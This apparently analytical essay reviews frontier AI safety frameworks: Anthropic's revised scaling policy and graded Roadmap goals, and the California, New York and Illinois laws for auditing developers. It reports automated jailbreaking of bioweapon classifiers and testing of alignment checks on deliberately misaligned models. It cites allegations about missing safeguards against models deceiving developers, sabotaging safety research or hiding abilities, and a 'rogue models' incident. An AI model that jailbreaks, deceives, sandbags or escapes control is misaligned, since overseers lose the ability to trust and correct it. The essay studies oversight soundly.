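Although Anthropic often changed its old policy, Karnofsky thinks it was too rigid. At its higher levels, the policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect future models from government-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought it might build such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He also thought that pausing alone would do little good because competitors would continue.

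He describes two harmful effects, the first of which was on planning. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because it was difficult but possible. For the next level, they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

The second effect was on risk assessment. If Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were still below those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

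This second point is a serious problem for anyone who relies on if-then commitments, because the stronger the promised response, the more a company stands to lose by admitting that the condition is met. A threshold described in words makes this worse by leaving more room to argue that a model hasn't quite reached it. Outsiders have only Karnofsky's word that the pressure didn't affect the results.

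His argument supports more than one remedy, however. Anthropic made the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous less severe, but it could instead have let someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the distorted assessments but not the problem of planning for a standard that nobody knew how to meet.

Risk management specialists also object that such thresholds describe an ability rather than a risk. If a model could help one in ten science graduates make a biological weapon, for example, it is unclear whether that counts as "significant" help. SaferAI found no stated limit on the probability of a catastrophe in any of the twelve frameworks, and without one, a company can present almost any new wording as a clarification.

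### The end of the pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops this commitment. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and it added a list of dated goals. But more demanding measures, such as protecting weights against the strongest attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

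Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the pause. It will delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Outsiders would find it very hard to check either condition, since both depend on a threshold that Anthropic has struggled to define and on what other companies are building in private. Anthropic itself expects it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

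The new version also keeps some of the pressure that Karnofsky disliked, though less than before. Declaring a model highly capable can still lead to a delay, and in some cases to an external review, which gives a company a reason not to answer honestly.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. From 2024 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

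Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this is still a big change. Under the old clause, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only in response to a reckless competitor, but now it can be the first to cross a threshold. A clause meant for responsible companies is also clearly weak if others copy it, because every developer can consider its competitors the reckless ones.

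### Trust after a broken promise

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them. He also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version but admits that the company and its staff had made the old commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, which he calls "pretty poor judgement".

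Karnofsky regrets that people treated the old policy as unchangeable and would like them to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments, and that without it a company would have little reason to keep its word. He therefore describes what remains as statements of intent, though he thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise in practice.

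Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best option. They had never thought a pause very likely, but they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

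Both replies are largely right, because they answer different questions. Williams and Freund ask what Anthropic should have done once it no longer intended to pause, and saying so was clearly better than pretending otherwise. Mowshowitz asks what outsiders can learn from the company's promises, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic dropped the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it, so nobody knows which it would have done.

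The change also removed a warning signal. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME*, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Regular risk reports may describe each step in more detail than a threshold could, but readers who find each report slightly more worrying than the last have no agreed point at which to object.

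Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. These are modest, and the board approval requirement still needs a usable threshold. But Karnofsky's objections hardly apply to them, because Anthropic knows how to hire people and hold a board vote, and neither commitment would give it much reason to understate what its models can do.

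## Anthropic's roadmap of dated goals

When Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, it also began publishing safety goals with target dates. It released the first edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) with the rewritten policy in February 2026. The roadmap had eight goals covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and the first two were due on 1 April.

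Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which the company will "openly grade" its progress. Anthropic does commit to maintaining a Roadmap, reporting whether it achieves the goals, and setting new ones when it does. These are commitments to a process, so Anthropic could miss every goal, publish the results, and still have followed its policy. Mowshowitz accordingly reads the whole new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

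Anthropic can change the goals at any time, although it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. It redacts parts of the public version of the roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. It shares the full text with its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

### Targets within reach

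Karnofsky thinks a goal works best as a forcing function when it is ambitious but achievable. Under the old policy, Anthropic asked which safeguards would keep the risk low and adopted those as its goals, even when nobody knew how to reach them. For the Roadmap, it asked whose help each goal would need, whether those people thought it was doable, and when the company might regret committing to it. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

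He thinks the old policy was effective mostly because everyone in the company knew that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it, not because of the threat of a pause. Missing a Roadmap goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

Karnofsky adds that a goal should remain worth reaching even if circumstances change. The old policy made staff concentrate on stopping the theft of model weights, and he worries that this led them to neglect less glamorous security work. One of the Roadmap's largest goals is to fix many of the small weaknesses that such work addresses.

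This is a good argument about how to run a company, but following it makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret. If Anthropic chooses goals that its staff expect to reach, a high success rate mostly shows that they judged their own abilities well. It doesn't show that the goals are enough to keep people safe, which is the question the old policy at least started from. Karnofsky himself isn't confident that the Roadmap will work.

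Anthropic partly makes up for this by stating its confidence in many of its goals. For example, it was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on time, but had only "moderate confidence" in a research goal. Reaching the research goal would therefore be more impressive. Percentages would be better, because outsiders could eventually check whether Anthropic reaches about 70% of the goals it gives a 70% chance.

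### Twelve goals and their results

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of goals the company has finished or changed. The table combines this archive with the Roadmap's update log, whose latest entry in a copy from late November is dated 19 October 2026. It includes the eight original goals, two that followed from the first of them, and two that Anthropic added in October.

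| Goal | Indicator | Original date | Revised date | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | One to three projects under way, with further goals | 1 April 2026 | None | Anthropic | Achieved, with two projects |
| Data-retention report | A finished internal report | 1 April 2026 | None | Anthropic | Achieved on 29 March, with no successor goal |
| Extreme-security project, Phase 1 | An inventory of components and a first analysis of costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | "Broadly achieved" |
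| Provable inference | A prototype | 30 September 2026 | None | Anthropic | "Broadly achieved" |
| Roadmap for policymakers | A set of policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic, but anyone can read the proposals | Fulfilled, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Several checks on training and behaviour | 1 October 2026 | None | Anthropic | Retired on 19 October without a dated replacement |
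| Internal red-teaming | Findings more substantial than those of outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Anthropic | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated attack investigations | A system that investigates misuse with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | None | Anthropic | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | Central records of critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | None | Anthropic | Open |
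| "Leveling up across the board" | A "strong majority" of listed security improvements | 1 July 2027 | None | Anthropic | Open, with two areas added in October |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | A published proposal | 15 December 2026 | None | Anthropic, but anyone can check publication | Open |
| Framework on the pace of AI | A published proposal or an explanation for its absence | 15 January 2027 | None | Anthropic, but anyone can check publication | Open |

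Seven of the twelve goals have a result. Anthropic counts six as achieved and has retired the other, so it has recorded no misses. The details are more mixed than this very good record suggests.

Anthropic also decides when to report results, because the policy sets no deadline for updating the log. Two projects were due on 30 September and the alignment goal on 1 October, but Anthropic did not publish the results until 19 October. That delay matters little, but a company with bad news could wait much longer.

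### Security projects with a new date

Anthropic calls its more experimental security research "moonshot" projects. In February it promised only to choose one to three of them by 1 April and set further goals for each. It chose two and set a date for each.

The first project was to find out how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical controls, and how much productivity it would lose. Phase 1, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the staff and money to speed up its work on everyday security weaknesses, which it expected to do more for safety.

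Anthropic's reason for the delay is respectable, and quite different from being unable to finish. But outsiders can't tell what the delay achieved, because the date for the everyday security work stayed at 1 July 2027 and Anthropic didn't state how much of that work the extra resources would complete.

In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow people down. It had not focused on physical security controls, "in favor of other work".

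Whether this counts as success depends on which description of the project is used. The deadline applied to the inventory and the preliminary analysis, and Anthropic went beyond these by building a prototype. But the wider project was also supposed to simulate physical controls. Anthropic's grade would have been much easier to check if it had graded the inventory, cost analysis, timeline analysis and physical controls separately.

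The log also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". These statements may be compatible, since isolating the computers that run finished models is easier than isolating a whole research company. Even so, the log lets readers ask what Anthropic learned between May and October.

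The second project was to develop a prototype of provable inference, a way to show that an answer came from a particular set of model weights. Without it, an attacker who altered a model after training might go unnoticed. Anthropic built a prototype that checks outputs in its production systems. The company also began signing all internal traffic of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), which has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

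This is more specific than most evidence in the log. However, on the day it graded the goal, Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to reach the same assurance. The original goal was a technique that works "reliably, provably", and Anthropic doesn't specify how strong a guarantee the prototype gives. Outsiders should check whether the standard changed along with the name.

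### Goals that end in a document

Anthropic has agreed with some customers to keep none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Its goal was to write an internal report by 1 April on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March. Outsiders can't read it, so they know only that Anthropic considers it comprehensive.

Anthropic also promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal on data retention or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it would not. It was starting a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, but it thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. This may be true, since a forcing function is meant to work on employees. But internal processes don't let outsiders follow the work, as a public goal would. Anthropic kept both promises,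 but readers still have no date or indicator for the project that came out of the report.

The roadmap for policymakers was due on 1 July. A week later, Anthropic announced that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled this goal. The goal was a set of "ambitious policy proposals" to manage AI risks worldwide without unnecessarily limiting AI's benefits, and many documents could fit that description. But the framework is public, so readers who think it too timid can at least use its text to make their case.

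### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The goal of upholding it, due on 1 October, had four main parts. Anthropic would:

1. keep the public Constitution up to date;
2. check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution;
3. assess its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model;
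4. thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are aligned, probably by checking whether its methods catch models that it has deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Anthropic changed the first part in July and called the change a clarification. It had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the Constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 August, the old deadline would be 30 May and the new one 30 October. There is a good case for the new rule, because a draft that hasn't shaped any deployed model affects few people. But the rule is clearly looser, and readers can see this only because the archive has both versions.

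On 19 October Anthropic retired the whole goal. It reported that the public Constitution was up to date and that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent reports on new models. It had tested its alignment arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of its assessments that didn't need interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. It therefore seems to have fallen short on something it had been fairly sure of, although it had warned at the time that it needed to do more testing.

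Anthropic also ran the check on its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later check flagged nothing. Stopping was reasonable if the check works, but a check that can't detect bad data would also find nothing. Anthropic could test the check by planting a few bad examples in the sample. It reports no such test, although it planned a similar one for its alignment assessments.

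An outside scorer would probably have given this goal partial credit, but Anthropic withdrew it while it considers which goals work best for alignment. Alignment, the area concerned with models that cause harm on their own, is now the only one of the Roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal. Its only remaining time limit is the 90-day rule. Anthropic still expects to be "consistently implementing" alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

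### Twenty-four comparisons

Anthropic's best result is for red-teaming. It uses classifiers, which are separate filters, to block dangerous requests and answers, and it pays outsiders bug bounties for finding jailbreaks that get past them. In February it aimed to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together. The test was whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

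To meet the goal, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September on its classifiers for biological weapons. The system and the human participants worked on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

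Beating the best human is a high standard. If 100 people and an equally skilled system each submit one attempt, the system will come first only about once in 101 contests. But the system may have made thousands of attempts and kept the best. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or the cost of running the system.

The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because a trick that works for one question may work for the other seven. If they were independent and the two sides were equally strong, the chance of the system winning all 23 contests that weren't tied would be 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million. If only the eight questions are independent, the chance is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. If only the three classifiers are, it is 1 in 8. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for such a consistent result, but the evidence against it is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests.

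A more serious problem is that the best submission doesn't measure the participants' collective ability. Suppose people find ten different weaknesses in a classifier, the worst of which scores 60 for severity, and the system finds one that scores 70. The system would win a comparison of best submissions, but a company that fixed only the weakness it found would leave the other ten open. To judge whether the system's findings were more substantial "in aggregate", a reader would need to know how many different weaknesses each side found.

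The log also omits how Anthropic scored the submissions, who scored them, and whether the scorers knew which ones came from the machine. The goal set in February included neither these details nor the eight questions. It mentioned chemical as well as biological weapons, while the published comparison covers only biological ones.

Even so, Anthropic probably has a very strong method of finding jailbreaks, and had it almost three months early. This is progress on the objective as the company wrote it, but it doesn't measure how safe the classifiers are, because finding weaknesses helps only if someone fixes them. An automated system that can outdo the best bounty submissions within two days is even slightly alarming, since attackers may eventually build a similar one.

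Strong classifiers also protect only the conversations they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. A perfect red-teaming score would not have revealed this gap, because the system tested the filters, not whether Anthropic had switched them on.

Outsiders can't currently verify the result. Bounty participants know their own submissions but not the machine's. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account but gives no date. It could release all 24 pairs of scores, the scoring rules and the number of distinct weaknesses without revealing any jailbreaks. An independent evaluator could also rescore the submissions without knowing whether the participants or the machine produced them.

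### Hard to judge or easy to meet

The goals that remain open differ greatly in how demanding they are and how easily outsiders can judge them. By July 2027, Anthropic wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, parts of which it has redacted. If the list had 20 items, 11 would be a bare majority and 19 would surely be a strong one, but informed people could disagree about whether 13 was strong.

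Anthropic can also change the list. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building more of its own infrastructure. Additions like these can move a completion score in either direction. A company that has completed 14 of 20 items scores 70%. Adding five unfinished items lowers its score to 56%, while adding five it has already completed raises it to 76%. Anthropic's additions seem sensible, but anyone grading the roadmap in July 2027 would need to show the original items separately for the grade to be fair.

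Counting items is also an odd way to measure this goal, because Anthropic itself says security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". A company could complete 18 of 20 improvements and lose its model weights through one of the other two. A larger count doesn't solve this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That suggests a lot of work, but outsiders can't tell how many issues remain or how many of the fixed ones were serious.

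The goal for 15 January 2027 has the opposite problem. Anthropic will publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. Anyone will be able to check whether it did, but Anthropic can miss the goal only by publishing nothing. The promise on data retention had the same form, and Anthropic met it with a short explanation.

The proposal on embedded evaluators, due a month earlier, is a better compromise. Embedded evaluators are independent but work inside a developer, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. The proposal has to cover how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so a reader can check for each topic and object if any is missing.

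The Roadmap's heading for "Eyes on everything" sets a weaker standard than Anthropic's policy. In the policy, Anthropic plans to "achieve" a state in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to look for problems in them. In the heading, the goal is only "moving toward" this state. A single new log would meet that goal, so Anthropic should be graded on the fuller description under the heading, which calls for comprehensive, centralised records.

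### The company as its own judge

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call grading its own homework. The three parts of this objection don't apply equally to every goal.

Because Anthropic sets its own goals, it can leave out what is difficult or inconvenient. Mowshowitz objected that none of Anthropic's planned safeguards for automated AI research addressed the central danger, that AI's abilities could suddenly increase very fast. In October, Anthropic added a goal on the pace of AI development that at least addresses this danger, although the goal is to propose policy rather than to slow development.

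Anthropic judges its own progress, which matters most for goals that use words such as "broadly" and "strong", and much less for a goal to publish a document by a set date. Redaction does the most harm when it hides the criterion itself, as with the list of security improvements, because outsiders then have no way to check the grade.

Many companies instead choose a plan without dates. If Anthropic had written only that it was "exploring extreme security" and "working to uphold Claude's Constitution", both statements would have been true in February and in October. Nobody would have noticed the delay of four and a half months, the missing physical controls or the retired alignment goal. Williams and Freund also think the Roadmap makes Anthropic's plans easier to assess than its old policy did, because the old policy barely explained how the company would reach its higher safety standards.

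The log is better evidence of where Anthropic fell short than of where it succeeded. A company has little reason to invent a delay or to claim falsely that it did less testing than it intended, so outsiders can mostly believe these admissions. But it has an obvious reason to be generous when deciding whether it has "broadly achieved" a goal.

Employees are a partial check, because they can compare the public log with the full Roadmap. But they work for the company, and Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel is for violations of the policy; missing a goal is not a violation. The policy also requires each Risk Report to discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, but Anthropic writes those reports too. Anthropic's annual outside review covers procedures and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the log exists without assessing whether the red-teaming system is effective.

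Outside reviewers can reach quite different conclusions from the company. METR examined one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR for that review, so it could presumably do the same for a review of a Roadmap goal.

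The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also help by writing a page of commentary on each round of Roadmap results, which would take very little work. The Trust already receives the unredacted Roadmap, and according to Anthropic's (2026) version history, it has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since April. Anthropic's (2026) Public Benefit Report, another self-assessment, already ends with commentary from the Trust. However, the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it can't replace an independent judge.

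### Safety work that was not on the Roadmap

Some of Anthropic's largest safety measures were never Roadmap goals. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several of them in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur.

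Amodei also promised a waiting period. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing later models. This rule has a fixed length and a clear starting point, so an auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check it fairly easily. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That condition is harder to check because it again depends on the company's own judgment.

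Someone who followed only the Roadmap would therefore have underestimated how much safety work was going on. Any list of goals has this limitation, because a company may respond to new information in ways it didn't plan. This is also a reason for Anthropic to record such decisions in the log, where readers could compare them with the goals those decisions delayed or replaced.

### Roadmaps from other developers

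Anthropic's policy doesn't require its Roadmap to be good. Karnofsky accepts this, because he expects outsiders to compare companies' actual roadmaps and put pressure on those with weak ones. Anthropic, Williams and Freund all hope that other developers will publish their own roadmaps.

Three years before Anthropic's Roadmap, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment. That goal set a single distant deadline for an enormous problem, whereas Anthropic's smaller goals had produced seven results within eight months. Outsiders could question each result while there was still time to change course.

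Comparable roadmaps would make self-grading less of a problem. If a rival published a similar list of security improvements and completed 90% of it by July 2027, Anthropic would find it harder to call 65% a strong majority. But the companies would have to describe their improvements in similar terms, or each could choose an easier list.

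## Auditing developers against their own frameworks

Anthropic can miss a goal on its Roadmap without breaking any rule. Until January 2026, developers could break their safety frameworks almost as freely. *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect that month, makes the largest developers legally responsible for following their frameworks. It requires each of them to publish its own framework but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The state can then compare the company's conduct with what it published.

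These duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

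### Ten topics and no minimum standard

The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The thresholds don't have to be numerical. A company could apparently cover the topic of outside evaluators by writing that it decides case by case whether to involve them. The law standardises only the list of topics, although legislators justified it by the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

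The law is more useful as a source of evidence. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, though the public can't obtain these. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. This protection could matter more than the published summaries, because an employee may know that a promised test never took place.

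Companies can still rewrite their frameworks. The law requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that loosened a clause on 1 March could therefore leave the old version on its website until 31 March, while outsiders judged it by a text it no longer followed. The law also doesn't require the justification to be a good one. But it improves on the commitments made in Seoul, where signatories promised to explain changes without setting a deadline.

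### One violation or thirty

A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law doesn't define a violation. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, then releases three models without the test and leaves each on the market for ten days. This could be one violation for ignoring the clause, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or three violations at one per model, with a maximum of $3 million, or thirty at one per model per day, with a maximum of $30 million.

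*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) says that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of a breach. The law ties the amount only to severity, so a court would have to decide whether duration matters.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law makes no such exception for failing to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may escape a penalty for saying it complied but still face one for the breach. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to the original bill added the exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

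### How an auditor would test a clause

Suppose a company's framework contains this promise: "Before we release a model that we class as High for cybersecurity, two outside firms will each spend at least 100 hours attacking its safeguards." An auditor would list every model the company released during the year being audited and find those classed as High. The auditor would then collect the firms' contracts and timesheets and compare them with the release dates.

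Say there were two such models. For the first, the firms spent 120 and 140 hours. For the second, they spent 110 and 85 hours, and the slower firm finished two days after the release. The auditor can report the breach and its extent: 15 hours too few, and two days late. To catch a third model that the company wrongly classed below High, the auditor would have to repeat the company's capability tests, or at least examine them closely.

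Suppose a company's framework says, "We may consider outside testing of High models, as appropriate." The company has complied even if nobody there ever discussed testing, because "may" allows it not to consider testing at all.

Small changes in wording greatly affect what an auditor can check. If the company writes that it "will consider" outside testing, the auditor can ask who considered it and when. If the company also promises to record its reasons for not testing, the auditor can ask for a signed note dated before the release. The note might be a poor one, but two auditors would agree on whether it exists, so they can check whether the company kept this promise without a numerical target.

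"We will carry out outside testing, as appropriate" falls in between. The auditor has to judge what was appropriate, and the company's own past practice is the best guide. If outsiders tested four of its five High models, the company should be able to explain what was different about the fifth.

SB 53 itself has a clause of this kind, which requires large developers to "review and, as appropriate, update" their frameworks at least once a year. An auditor could easily confirm that a review took place, but would need to know a lot about AI risk to judge whether an update was due.

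### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A clause can also be firm but unclear, like the one at issue in the first public allegation under SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

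OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. On OpenAI's reading, a High cybersecurity rating triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

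Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

An auditor would have to decide what the clause means before looking at any records. If a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, the auditor only needs to check whether they were in place. If autonomy is also necessary, the auditor also has to judge the model's autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledges it has no definitive way to measure.

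OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity but was treating it as High anyway. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the model fell short. The proxy tests may have justified this. But if OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

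The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI could have clarified its own framework at any time, but published its narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it. This doesn't prove a violation, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI clarified the framework or changed it. Under SB 53, a material change requires a revised framework and a justification.

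California's Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after an incident with rogue OpenAI models, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The incident doesn't settle the question, because a model can misbehave even when every promised safeguard is in place.

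### Annual audits in Illinois

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could at least have established which safeguards existed in February. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

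Illinois passed a frontier AI safety law in July 2026. It is one of three states with such laws, along with California and New York, and the only one that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later.

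Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework;
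- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework;
- the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and the information reviewed.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General can request the report, but again with redactions, so the Attorney General, who is the only official who can sue, may not see all of it.

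Auditing a developer against its own framework is mostly a compliance audit. If the framework contains only clauses like "we may consider outside testing", the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit also includes an assessment of internal controls. This goes a bit further, because an auditor could criticise a developer whose safety officer has no power to delay a release. Outsiders who scored the White House commitments had a lot of trouble with the word "empowered", but an auditor who can read the company's rules and interview its staff is much better placed to apply it.

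"Substantially complied" is undefined, and an auditor can't settle what it means by counting clauses. A developer that followed 38 of the 40 clauses in its framework may have published two reports late or released two dangerous models without safeguards. The auditor has to judge how much each breach matters.

Developers also choose their auditors. Even with result-based fees banned, auditors still want to be hired again next year, and developers will probably prefer those who read ambiguous clauses generously. Publishing the methods helps because other experts can then see a lenient reading and object to it.

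### New York and the White House Accord

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten topics as SB 53, but developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. A one-sentence description of a developer's approach to outside testing would be hard to call detailed. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that office can make rules, which could perhaps specify what "in detail" requires.

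On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

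| | Duties begin | The company's own text | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | How it "approaches" ten topics | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 for an annual disclosure filing, January 2028 for the framework and audit | How it "approaches" the same ten | Every year, with a redacted public report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
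| White House Accord | No date | No published framework required | Yes, but with no schedule or public report | None |

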